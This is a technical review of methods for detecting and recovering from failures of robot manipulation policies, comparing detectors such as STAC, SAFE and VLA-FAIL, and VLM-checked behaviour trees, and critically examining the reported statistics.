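A statistical check called STAC looks for erratic actions. The policies in these tests plan 16 actions ahead, carry out the first four or eight, and then plan again from new camera data. The old and new plans overlap, and they should roughly agree if the scene is developing as the policy expected. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, since the policy has an element of chance and may pass an obstacle on the left or the right. STAC instead samples 32 or 256 plans each time and measures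 the statistical distance D between the two sets. Its score is the running total

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

after j rounds of replanning. The total rises quickly after a large disagreement and slowly but steadily if the robot jitters. STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold.

A VLM checks whether the robot is making progress. It receives about one video frame per second from the start of the run, a detailed description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It is prompted to write questions about the motion of the robot and the objects, answer them, compare the progress with the time left, and conclude with "ok" or "failure". The time limit helps it distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. In the experiments, the VLM checked each run twice. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the VLM does.

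The table gives the share of failures detected, followed by the share of successful runs with a false alarm. In Close Box, two simulated arms fold down the lids of a box, and in Cover Object they lay a cloth over a box. Push Chair used a real robot and had only ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Test | STAC | VLM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
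| Close Box, mainly lack of progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Cover Object, mainly lack of progress | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The combination detected the most failures in every test, but in simulation it also raised more false alarms than either part alone. The VLM results are somewhat flattering because the table uses a different model for each task, GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Cover Object, and someone with a new task would not know in advance which to choose. With the models swapped and the same kind of video prompt, GPT-4o raised a false alarm in 95% of successful Cover Object runs, and Claude did so in 65% of successful Close Box runs.

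Video was essential for the Close Box task. When GPT-4o received only the latest image, it labelled every run a failure, apparently because it could not tell whether the lids had closed.

GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer, long enough for an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second to travel 1.4 metres. Agia and colleagues argue that lack of progress rarely needs an urgent response, which is reasonable for a stalled robot. But the VLM's alarms also came late in the run. In Cover Object, Claude's came 12 seconds into a task with a limit of about 13. These times appear to exclude the model's response time, because Agia and colleagues ran the detectors on recorded runs. An alarm this late can prevent the next step from building on a failure, but it leaves almost no time to rescue the current step.

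### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Sentinel and several later detectors set their alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that needs only successful runs and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Suppose a robot completes nine successful runs with these final scores:

11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 23, 31

The designer will accept false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs. With M runs and an accepted rate δ, the threshold is the score in position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 23, so the alarm goes off at any score above 23.

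If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the first nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 23 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 20%.

STAC's total never falls during a run, so a run that ends below the threshold was below it at every check. Limiting false alarms at the end of the run therefore limits them across all the repeated checks.

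A stricter limit on false alarms needs more successful runs. A 5% limit needs at least 19, because with only nine the threshold would have to be the tenth score, which does not exist. Agia and colleagues aimed for 5% and had 50 successful runs for each simulated task, but only ten for Push Chair. A threshold taken from ten scores cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eleven, so it could not guarantee their 5% limit.

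The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. A 10% limit also does not mean that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, up to nine of the successful runs could trigger false alarms on average, while at most ten runs could trigger correct ones. The limit is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the false-alarm rate can be higher with an unlucky set.

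The guarantee on false alarms no longer holds when conditions change. A new object or a different camera position can raise the scores of successful runs, so more of them cross the old threshold. False alarms also rose significantly when Agia and colleagues set the threshold from the demonstrations used to train the policy, because the policy's own successful movements differ from the demonstrated ones. The guarantee does not cover the VLM. If two detectors each have a false-alarm limit of 5%, up to 10% of successful runs can trigger at least one of them.

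### Code-as-Monitor: a VLM writes the check in advance

Having a VLM write a program to do the checking avoids the delay of querying the VLM repeatedly. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to detect both failures and warning signs, such as a pan starting to tilt before the food slides out.

At the start of each subgoal, GPT-4o lists what must hold during the movement and what must hold at the end. While a robot carries bread in a pan, for example, the bread must stay in the pan and the pan must stay level. A separate trained model finds the relevant parts in images from two cameras. The system reduces these parts to a few points, lines or surfaces in three dimensions, and draws them on the images with numbers. GPT-4o then writes code that does arithmetic on their positions. A simplified check for the pan might be:

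```
if angle(pan_surface, horizontal) > 15 degrees:
    return False, "the pan is tilting"
```

A tracking program follows the points as the robot moves, and the code runs repeatedly without calling the VLM again. If a check fails, the robot stops and GPT-4o uses the returned sentence to choose a new subgoal.

The comparison system, DoReMi, repeatedly queries a VLM about the current image. Both systems supervised the same policies while the researchers dropped, moved or tilted objects. In simulated block stacking with the highest chance of a dropped block, the success rate was 88% with Code-as-Monitor and 77% with DoReMi. When the robot had to sweep half of a pile of blocks into an area and then stop, the success rate was 75% with Code-as-Monitor and 17% with DoReMi.

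In a simulated tea-pouring task, the policy succeeded in 10% to 20% of runs without a monitor, in none with DoReMi and in 30% to 50% with Code-as-Monitor. DoReMi made the policy worse, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to misjudgements from single images, in which the teapot's tilt is hard to see. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

In tests on a real arm with a dexterous hand, people moved the object during the grasp or took it out of the hand afterwards. The policy did not respond to changes in the scene and never succeeded on its own. Across the eight combinations of object type and disturbance, success averaged 95% with Code-as-Monitor and 74% with DoReMi.

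Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system and did not measure missed failures or false alarms separately. The comparison with DoReMi still supports writing the check in advance, since DoReMi could also trigger new attempts. The method fails if GPT-4o omits an important condition or the cameras lose sight of a part. With one camera view instead of two, average success at putting a book on a shelf fell from 65% to 40%. For a peg and a hole, the error in the tracked points would also have to be smaller than the gap between the two parts.

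### Reading the policy's internal features

A VLA's internal features, the lists of numbers passed between its layers, may already show that a run is going badly. A competing approach uses these features to detect failures, without a separate VLM.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a network of one or two layers to turn features from the VLA's last layer into a failure score. Each robot run used for training needs only a success or failure label, not the time of the failure. The network runs in less than a millisecond. Its alarm threshold varies during the run and is set using a version of conformal prediction for whole curves.

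The researchers wanted a detector that works on new tasks, so they held some tasks out of training. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run received a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing gives 50%. Across four combinations of VLA and simulator, the two versions of the network averaged 81% to 82% on familiar tasks and 77% to 78% on new ones. The best of the other methods averaged 74% on new tasks, and STAC averaged 65% on the combinations where it could be used. STAC had ten sampled plans at each step, far fewer than Agia and colleagues used, but sampling them still slowed one VLA by a factor of 1.5 and another by 2.2.

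In two of the examples, the policy missed the grasp and still went on to the placing motion, which is the "state mismatch" that Yu and Qiu often found. The score crossed the threshold as this happened, so the features seem to contain information about the failure that the policy does not use to recover.

The detector's main drawback is that it requires examples of failed runs. The real-robot test used 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. The detector also depends on one policy's features, so a new policy requires a new detector.

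Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid collecting failures by measuring how unusual the features are. After fine-tuning a VLA, they pass its training data through it once and record the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features. During a run, the score for features x is the squared Mahalanobis distance

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

which is large when x is far from the mean in a direction in which the training features varied little. They calculate it separately for each future action in the plan and take the largest value.

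However, a policy can succeed in unfamiliar conditions. When Agia and colleagues used box sizes outside the training range, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but three detectors based on the unfamiliarity of images or point clouds raised an alarm in every successful run. VLA-FAIL therefore needs calibration runs that include some novelty and a threshold that allows for it.

VLA-FAIL also uses a method similar to STAC that needs less computation. It compares the single plan the policy has already made with the overlapping part of the next one, divides the difference by the robot's speed, and smooths the result over time. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its scores exceeds its threshold. On a desktop graphics card, it increased the time per plan from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA, a smaller model.

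The researchers tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy, and in simulation. One of their measures, average precision, is 1.00 if every failed run scores higher than every successful one. Another penalises late alarms and counts a missed failure as an alarm at the very end, so lower values are better. The simulation averages show why both are useful:

| Policy and detector | Average precision | Lateness |
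|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, STAC | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| X-VLA, VLA-FAIL | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| π0.5, STAC | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| π0.5, VLA-FAIL | 0.72 | 0.47 |

STAC separated failures from successes almost perfectly with X-VLA, but it detected failures later than VLA-FAIL. With π0.5, VLA-FAIL did better on both measures, though its average precision of 0.72 still leaves many errors.

Combining the two scores did not always help. In a real kitchen task with π0.5, comparing plans alone gave an average precision of 0.99, which fell to 0.74 when the researchers added the feature distance. They still prefer the combination because it is more consistent across tasks.

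VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features and plans may both look normal. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a VLM for these cases. This would divide the work as Sentinel does, but with a faster check on the policy.

### Changed scenes

A detection threshold set on a tidy laboratory table may not suit a cluttered one. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the SAFE detector with extra objects, different backgrounds and reworded instructions, and with new objects and tasks on a real arm. To prepare the detector for such changes, they then reran the policy with distracting objects added or the instruction rephrased, and used these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

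They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right (P) with the share of failures detected (R) as 2PR/(P + R). The table averages it over nine threshold settings and includes a program that labels every run a failure:

| Policy | Always "failure" | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
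| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The added runs helped in all four cases, but with π0 on the real arm, both detectors scored below the program that always answers "failure". Such a program gets a high F1 when failures are common, because F1 doesn't count successful runs that are correctly identified. Even so, the original detector must have missed many failures in that test to score only 0.41.

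Preparing the detector for change with added runs does not restore the conformal guarantee. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that it may still fail if the robot meets a change unlike any in those runs. In an encouraging result, training the detector in simulation and then setting its threshold with altered runs on the real arm worked better than using the small set of real runs for both.

### Disturbed camera images

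The images can also be wrong. If a camera freezes while the gripper closes, the VLM receives images of a gripper that never moved, and the policy acts on the same outdated images. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the images, the joint positions and the recent actions describe the same movement. If the joints have moved but the gripper in the image has not, the image is probably old.

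ActFovea then tries a repair suited to the problem, such as shifting a delayed image to match the arm's current position. It checks the actions the policy would produce from the repaired image before allowing them. If the image stays frozen, ActFovea stops the robot.

The tests used π0 on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs for each condition. The table gives success rates and includes a simple alternative that makes the policy replan more often:

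| Disturbance | No protection | More frequent replanning | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| Actions drift off course | 83.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Images arrive three frames late | 76.2% | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| A pattern covers part of each image | 49.3% | 32.4% | 90.3% |

More frequent replanning worked about as well against drifting actions but made the two image problems worse. Another simple rule paused the robot whenever its images were old. When images arrived late, the pause never ended, so success fell to zero.

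When the images were frozen, ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs, after an average of two further small movements. Without ActFovea, the policy completed only 3% of these runs, so stopping prevented few successes.

ActFovea's large gain against the covering pattern probably overstates how much it would help with a dirty lens or glare. The researchers made the disturbance by blending a fixed pattern into the images after a clean start. ActFovea estimates that pattern from the last clean image and reverses the blending, so the repair closely matches the way the disturbance was made. The researchers did not test ActFovea on a real robot.

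### Predicting a failure before contact

The most useful alarm would come before the peg touches the block. Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Code-as-Monitor can anticipate a failure when a visible condition, such as a tilting pan, precedes it. *ReAP* (2026) proposes predicting the risk of particular actions instead of recognising visible failures. For the peg, such a prediction would have to distinguish a movement that ends in the hole from one that ends on the rim, even though both start from the same image.

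Detectors based on internal features sometimes give early warnings. *SAFE* compares its alarms with hand-marked times for when each failed run went wrong, and finds that some alarms may have come earlier. But the training method rewards high scores throughout a failed run, including before any mistake. An early alarm may therefore reflect a difficult starting scene rather than a prediction of a particular error.

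*VLA-Scope* (2026) explicitly includes the difficulty of the scene in its prediction. It estimates from the first image and the instruction how the situation differs from the training data, then combines this estimate with the actions so far and an average of the internal features. A simple statistical model turns these inputs into a probability of failure and shows how much each input contributed. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for individual internal features that correspond to recognisable events in the robot's behaviour. A supervisor could use such features to identify what is going wrong, which is not possible with a single risk score.

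### Compute, delay and failure data

The methods differ mainly in what they demand before and during a run:

| Method | Computing during the run | Delay | Needs recorded failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, in Sentinel | 32 to 256 sampled plans at each step | Small for small policies; ten samples slow a VLA 1.5 to 2.2 times | No |
| VLM, in Sentinel | Two video queries per run | 14.0 seconds per answer | No |
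| Code-as-Monitor | Point tracking and short programs; VLM calls for each subgoal | Checks run in real time once the code exists | No |
| SAFE | One small network | Under 1 millisecond | Yes |
| SAFECAST | Same as SAFE | Same as SAFE | Yes, including some from altered scenes |
| VLA-FAIL | Feature distance and comparison of plans | 1 to 3 milliseconds per plan | No, but needs the policy's training data |
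| ActFovea | Image checks and sometimes extra policy calls | Not reported | No |

The delays were measured on different computers and with different policies, but those differences can't explain the gap between milliseconds and 14 seconds. The VLM's time is from 2024, and newer models may answer faster.

SAFE and VLA-FAIL are fast but don't explain their alarms. A robot could use a fast detector to stop the arm, then ask a VLM what went wrong. Waiting for the VLM's answer would do little harm if the peg were resting on the table, but more if the robot had stopped halfway through pouring tea.

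## Trials of a behaviour tree that a vision-language model checks and extends

After an alarm stops the arm, the robot still needs a next action. A behaviour tree can choose that action if one of its conditions detects the problem, but someone has to think of the condition beforehand. Some researchers therefore let a planner build the tree and use a language model or VLM to identify the missing condition for the planner.

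### Backchaining

The planner works backwards from the goal, a method called backchaining. Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren (2016), in *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees*, introduced it for behaviour trees. The planner needs a list of the robot's skills with their preconditions and postconditions:

| Skill | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the peg | The gripper is empty | The peg is in the gripper |
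| Insert the peg | The peg is in the gripper | The peg is in the hole |

It builds the tree in steps:

1. The tree starts as a single condition, the goal "the peg is in the hole", and the robot runs it.
2. The condition fails, so the planner looks for a skill with that postcondition and finds "insert the peg".
3. It replaces the condition with a fallback. The first child is the same condition, and the second is a sequence containing the skill's preconditions and then the skill.
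4. The robot runs the new tree. If "the peg is in the gripper" fails, the planner expands it in the same way, using "grasp the peg".
5. This continues until the tree contains an action that the robot can start.

If several skills achieve the same condition, the planner puts them all in the fallback, so the robot can try another when one fails.

Each condition stays in the tree after the planner expands it, so the robot doesn't need to replan to pick up a dropped peg again or to skip an action that a person has already done.

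A new branch may conflict with an existing one. In a simulated example, a robot carrying a cube finds an object in its path. The robot needs an empty gripper to move the object, but it is holding the cube. The planner moves the new branch to the left, so that it runs earlier, until the conflict disappears. The robot then puts down the cube, clears the path and picks the cube up again. Colledanchise and colleagues assume that a workable order exists.

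The planner can expand only the conditions it has been given, so it will not clear a blocked hole unless the preconditions listed for "insert the peg" require the hole to be empty.

### A language model names the missing condition

*Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to find preconditions missing from a behaviour tree. GPT-4 first turns an instruction into goal conditions, and a planner builds a tree from them. When an action fails, in a simulation during planning or on the robot, GPT-4 receives the error message, a list of objects, a short description of the scene and the conditions it may choose from. It returns one or more missing preconditions. The system puts these before the failed action's other preconditions, and the planner expands them.

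In one example, the robot had to put a blue cube on a green one, but a red cube lay on top of the blue one. The grasp failed with the message "No collision free path found". GPT-4 chose a single condition, that nothing be on the blue cube, and the planner added a branch that picks up the red cube. The gripper was then full, which violated an existing condition that it be empty before a grasp, so the planner added a second branch to put the red cube down.

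The change to the tree is permanent, so the robot can handle the same problem later without consulting GPT-4. A mistaken condition would also stay in the tree and could make the robot do unnecessary work in every later run.

The researchers tested ten scenarios ten times each. In one, a locked cupboard produced only the message "Torque limit exceeded". In another, the floor stayed dirty after sweeping because the robot was not holding the mop. GPT-4 identified the missing preconditions every time. This shows that it can choose a suitable condition when given a correct written description of the scene, but it doesn't show how often a robot would then finish the task.

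The researchers also demonstrated four of the tasks on a YuMi, a two-armed industrial robot, but reported no success rate. In these demonstrations, GPT-4 wrote the scene description from a camera image. It tended to describe stacked cubes as one multicoloured block unless the prompt included the task instruction.

Styrud and colleagues left missing skills to future work. Research on missing preconditions continues with *CABTO* (2026), which looks for gaps such as a missing check that a container is open. Its tests covered 21 goals on three robot platforms.

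### Checking the scene before the robot moves

Ahmad and colleagues replaced the error message with images, so that a VLM could find the missing condition before any action failed. Their 2024 simulation study had four scenarios: a small obstacle in the hole, a large obstacle in front of it, a cube on top of an object to be lifted, and a door whose handle must be turned first. They ran ten trials of each, and the model found a suitable repair in all 40.

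Images mattered only in the scenario with the large obstacle. Without them, the model succeeded in 30% of those trials, or 60% when the prompt also covered whether a proposed skill was physically feasible. The obstacle's size determines whether the gripper can grasp it, which is apparently hard to infer from text. With the small obstacle, the cube and the door, the model succeeded in every trial without images, so these scenarios provide little evidence about vision.

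The 40 trials are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers set the model's randomness low, so ten trials of one scenario are close to ten copies of the same answer. All four scenarios contained a failure, so the study could not show whether the model would propose repairs for a tree that needed none.

### Checks during the task

The 2025 system by Ahmad and colleagues keeps this advance check and adds others while the robot works. All of them use GPT-4o, which receives images from a front and a side camera, the tree, and the lists of skills and conditions. In the peg task, they work as follows:

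| Check | When | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance check | Once, before the robot moves | A black cube is in the hole | Add "hole not occupied" as a precondition of placing the peg |
| Verifier, preconditions | Before each skill | A person has put a red object in the gripper | Mark "gripper empty" as false, so the tree puts the object down |
| Verifier, postconditions | After each skill | The peg is on top of the block, not inside it | Report failure, so the tree tries again |
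| Suggestor | When a skill is likely to fail because a precondition is missing from the tree | A red object is in the hole | Add "hole not occupied" |
| Skill proposal | Before or during the task | An obstacle is too large to grasp | Propose a "push" skill |

The verifier checks conditions already in the tree, and the suggestor looks for missing ones. GPT-4o reports whether conditions hold or proposes changes, and the planner turns these into actions, so GPT-4o never controls the arm.

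A simplified tree for the peg looks like this before the repair:

```
Fallback
├── Condition: is the peg in the hole?
└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── Condition: is the peg in the gripper?
    │   └── Action: grasp the peg
    └── Action: insert the peg
```

Adding "hole not occupied" as a precondition of the insertion produces a new branch:

```
Fallback
├── Condition: is the peg in the hole?
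└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback                                  (new)
    │   ├── Condition: is the hole unoccupied?    (new)
    │   └── Action: move the obstacle aside       (new)
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── Condition: is the peg in the gripper?
    │   └── Action: grasp the peg
    └── Action: insert the peg
```

When a cube is in the hole, the new condition fails and the robot moves the cube aside. On later ticks the condition succeeds, so the robot grasps and inserts the peg. If a person removes the cube first, the robot skips moving it. The new branch comes before the grasp because a robot with one gripper can't pick up the cube while holding the peg. The repair works only if the system judges the new condition correctly, which the formal guarantees for behaviour trees assume.

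*Towards Self-Reliant Robots* (Ahmad, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, shows a similar repair in more detail. In that repair, moving the obstacle takes three actions: grasping it, reaching to a free spot and opening the gripper.

Adding a new skill takes more work than adding a new condition, because a person has to complete the template that GPT-4o proposes. The template has a name, preconditions and postconditions, the last two drawn only from conditions the system already knows. According to Ahmad, someone must also set values such as the force of a push, or have the robot learn them.

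The verifier runs only before and after a skill, so it cannot interrupt a movement that is going wrong. Ahmad and colleagues plan to add conditions that must hold throughout a skill.

### The scene graph and the execution history

GPT-4o also receives a scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them, such as "the peg is on the block". One program finds the objects in the camera images and another outlines and tracks them. The system works out each object's position and orientation from depth measurements, which, according to Ahmad, it matches to models of objects scanned in advance.

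Simple geometric rules then determine the relations. One object is "on" another if its bottom is slightly above the other's top surface, and "inside" if its whole outer shape fits within the other's cavity. The system updates the graph 15 times per second, changing only the parts that differ.

When a peg is on the rim, these rules may determine the answer before GPT-4o receives the question. If the graph contains "on" where the tree requires "inside", GPT-4o only has to compare two words. This is useful in practice, but it makes it harder to tell how much the VLM contributes.

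The execution history is a log of the skills the robot has run. It lists when each skill ran, whether its conditions held before and after, and how the scene graph changed. For the peg on the rim, it would record that the robot held the peg before placing it and that the peg ended up on the block. It could also help when a person takes an object off the table while the arm is approaching, because the earlier entry would show that the object had been there.

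### Results on 16 recorded failures

Ahmad and colleagues tested the system on 16 prerecorded failures from three tasks on the YuMi robot: inserting a peg, sorting objects by colour and putting an object in a drawer. They repeated each case ten times and compared the advance check alone, the checks during the task alone, and the two together:

| Measure | Advance check | Checks during the task | Both |
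|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 31.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected | 31.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Causes identified | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrections successful | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skill suggestions correct | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The 31.25% equals 5 of 16 cases. The advance check apparently handled every failure it detected, but it could not detect those that only appeared later, such as when an object was hidden in a closed drawer. The checks during the task reached 100% without the advance check, so its benefit is efficiency. For example, if the robot finds the cube before grasping the peg, it doesn't have to put the peg down again.

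The researchers also ran each task ten times without a failure and found no false alarms. Finally, they removed parts of the system. If these tests used the same 160 runs, the percentages correspond to the following numbers of failed runs:

| Removed | Success | Failed runs out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two images | 98% | About 3 |
| Both images | 95% | 8 |
| Scene graph | 91.25% | 14 |
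| Execution history | No significant change | Not reported |

These differences are too small to rank the components. Eight failures could come from one case that failed in eight of its ten repeats. The researchers note that the 95% without images also depends on an accurate scene graph. That graph comes from the cameras, so the result shows that GPT-4o rarely needs the images once other programs have turned them into text. The history may matter more in longer tasks.

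### How much the 100% can support

The 160 runs contain only 16 different failures. Repeating a failure shows whether GPT-4o answers consistently, but gives little evidence of how it would handle other failures. If the 160 runs were independent, a perfect score would rule out a true success rate below about 98% at the 95% confidence level. If each failure counts once, it rules out only rates below about 83%.

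Even the lower figure is valid only if the 16 cases are a random sample of what can go wrong, but the system's developers chose them and may have favoured failures they could express with their conditions and skills. A loose cable or a cracked peg would require a condition that is not on the list.

Another limitation is that the test used recordings. A robot cannot act on a correction in a recorded scene, so "task success" here presumably means that the system produced a suitable repair. A live robot may still miss the cube it is trying to remove, or push the block out of place.

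The result is also far better than GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 0.69 in FailBench, but Ahmad and colleagues gave the model an easier problem, with known objects, two chosen camera positions, explicit conditions and a scene graph. Such preparation may be realistic in a factory, where the same parts appear every day, but less so in a home.

The false-alarm rate is also quite uncertain, even though no false alarms occurred in 30 runs. If the rate is p per run, the chance of seeing none in 30 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the test rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one run in ten. For any single task, with ten runs, it rules out only rates above 26%.

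The rate per run would also rise with the number of checks. Inserting a peg involves at least five checks: one in advance, and one before and one after each of the two skills. A ten-skill task would involve at least 21.

The comparison does not include a behaviour tree without a VLM. Such a tree could check its conditions with the scene graph's rules, and it might handle the peg on the rim just as well. The response in that case is to retry the placement, so a retry triggered by a simple sensor would be another useful comparison. The VLM's distinctive contribution is to name conditions and skills missing from the tree, but the study does not report how many of the 16 cases required this.

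### Later figures from the thesis

Ahmad also reports that the 2025 system succeeded in all 50 simulated trials of the kitchen failures from REFLECT. This rules out a failure rate above about 6% on trials of that kind, again assuming the trials are independent.

The thesis also describes 30 trials on the real robot, ten per task, in which people or objects disturbed the work at various stages. The complete system succeeded in all of them. Without the advance check, it also succeeded every time but took 30% longer because it had to retry some skills. These trials are better evidence than the recordings because the robot had to carry out the repairs, although the developers again chose the disturbances.

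The thesis gives a failure rate of 69% for the advance check alone, which is hard to reconcile with this description because no whole number of failures in 30 trials rounds to 69%. Eleven failures in 16 cases would give 69%, so the figure probably comes from the recorded test. This makes the number of live trials behind each comparison uncertain.

Ahmad names slow VLM queries and the fixed list of conditions as limitations of the system. The system also gives no confidence score for its proposals, so the planner cannot treat doubtful repairs more cautiously than obvious ones.

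### A similar tree in other researchers' hands

In *LOGIV*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared their system with a related method that arranges the plan as a behaviour tree and inserts recovery actions when a required condition does not hold. They describe the method as an adaptation of earlier work, so its results don't directly measure the system by Ahmad and colleagues.

They used three learned policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, half from a collection called RoboTwin V2 and half from another called BiCoord. Each task had ten starting positions. In the disturbed runs, something changed partway through. For example, a pot moved 10 to 15 centimetres after the robot had lifted the can that belonged beside it. The table gives average success over the three policies:

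| Tasks | Policy alone | With the behaviour tree |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin V2, undisturbed | 72% | 77% |
| RoboTwin V2, disturbed | 50% | 69% |
| BiCoord, undisturbed | 42% | 53% |
| BiCoord, disturbed | 38% | 45% |

The tree helped all three policies on both sets of tasks, with and without disturbances. This is stronger evidence of a general benefit than the perfect scores on 16 cases, because the researchers had no reason to favour this method. But the policies got no recovery attempts when they ran without the tree, so part of the gain may come just from trying again.

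Restoring a broken condition was often not enough to complete the task, since the rest of the task still depended on the robot's policy. With one policy on BiCoord, the tree restored the condition in 80% of the cases where this was possible, but the robot completed only 48% of the disturbed tasks.

Lu and colleagues' own system, which traces which later actions depend on a broken condition, did slightly better than the tree in every simulated comparison. When a real robot had to plug in a network cable, the system raised successes only from two to three in ten. In most of the remaining failures, the robot aligned the plug correctly but did not push it fully into the socket.

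## Trials of behaviour trees whose conditions a vision-language model answers

The system by Ahmad and colleagues can only check conditions from a list that its developers wrote. In a simpler design, the tree stays the same throughout the task and a VLM evaluates its condition nodes from camera images. These conditions can be written in ordinary language, such as "the cup contains liquid". The robot must query the VLM each time it checks such a condition, whereas a tree repaired by Ahmad and colleagues' system needs fewer queries over time.

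### Conditions in free text

In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o both to write the conditions and to answer them. Before the task, the model receives the user's instruction, a scene description, a list of robot actions and some example trees. It then writes a tree, which the user can correct in a chat window or edit as text. Where the next action depends on what the robot sees, GPT-4o adds a condition node and writes the condition for it.

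When the robot reaches that node, a program copies the condition into a second prompt and sends it to GPT-4o with an image from the robot's camera. The model is to answer "yes" or "no" and give a one-sentence reason. The prompt also describes the model as helping visually impaired users and as a "five-time world champion in this game". Wake and colleagues report no test of whether this wording helps.

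A visual condition is either a "VisualCheck", which uses the view from wherever the robot is standing, or a "GoalCheck", which first sends the robot to a named place. For example, a robot that has just dropped a cup into a bin has to return to the table to see whether any cups remain. The robot repeats its main sequence of actions until the GoalCheck succeeds.

In the café trial, a humanoid robot had to clear two cups from a table, one containing coffee and one empty, and pour any liquid into a bucket before throwing the cup away. Both cups ended up in the bin in all ten runs, but the robot handled both correctly in only eight. In the other two, GPT-4o judged that a coffee-stained empty cup contained liquid, so the robot tried to empty it. Nothing blocked the camera's view, and a person could have judged the cup correctly from the same image.

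This mistake only wasted time, whereas the opposite mistake would have put coffee in the bin. With two errors in ten, the true error rate for stained cups could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The trial also provides little evidence about detecting failures. The GoalCheck apparently noticed the second cup each time, but no failed grasp or throw ever left a cup behind for it to detect.

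### A smoothie robot with a learned policy for each action

Suzuki and colleagues tested a tree with harder actions, in which a two-armed robot put fruit into a blender, closed the lid and operated the switch. The fruit was artificial and the blender had no power. A VLM compares images from before and after each action, and the robot calls a staff member after three failed attempts (see the theory section).

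Each action node runs its own learned policy. The researchers trained the policies on 200 to 400 demonstrations per action and gave each attempt 20 seconds. They compared π0.5 with Diffusion Policy, an imitation-learning method that forms a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. The table gives successes in ten attempts:

| Action | Diffusion Policy, one per action | π0.5 trained on fruit | π0.5 trained on all actions |
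|---|---|---|---|
| Insert strawberry | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Insert banana | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Insert kiwi | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Close lid | 7 | Not tested | 0 |
| Switch on | 10 | Not tested | 1 |
| Switch off | 10 | Not tested | 2 |

No single policy could do the whole task, so the researchers used π0.5 for the fruit and Diffusion Policy for the blender. With this combination the robot completed the task, retrying some grasps it had missed. The researchers report no measured success rate for complete runs, but estimate it at 0.34 from the success rates of the individual actions, assuming that attempts are independent.

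A smoothie with two strawberries, three other pieces of fruit and one lid to close would give that figure. With up to three attempts each, a strawberry succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, another fruit with probability 0.936 and the lid with probability 0.973. The estimate is then

0.657² · 0.936³ · 0.973 ≈ 0.34

With one attempt per action, the same calculation gives only about 0.01. Nearly all of the estimated success therefore comes from plain retries.

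The robot's unreliability at adding strawberries limits the result. If every other action were perfect, the estimate would rise only to 0.43, but if strawberries went in as reliably as bananas, it would rise to 0.70. For a smoothie with six strawberries, the estimate falls to 0.06. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the least reliable action, rather than the planning, determines how long a task the robot can manage. They suggest doing this calculation before the robot starts and involving a person in any action that is too unreliable. However, the inputs are rough, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

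The estimate also assumes that the VLM is always right, but Suzuki and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. With the theory section's illustrative rates (70% of failures caught, 20% false alarms), a strawberry would be in the blender and the VLM would confirm it in only 44% of cases, instead of 66%. In another 39%, the robot would continue without the strawberry.

Repeated ingredients create another problem. Once the first strawberry is in the blender, the condition "is the strawberry in the blender" stays true even if the robot drops the second one. The VLM has to go beyond the condition's literal wording and use the two images to judge whether another strawberry has gone in.

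Suzuki and colleagues recommend returning "failure" when the VLM is uncertain. They argue that a false alarm uses up at most the remaining attempts, while the consequences of a missed failure have no limit. This is reasonable for closing a lid, but less reasonable for adding fruit, because the robot would add it again after a false alarm.

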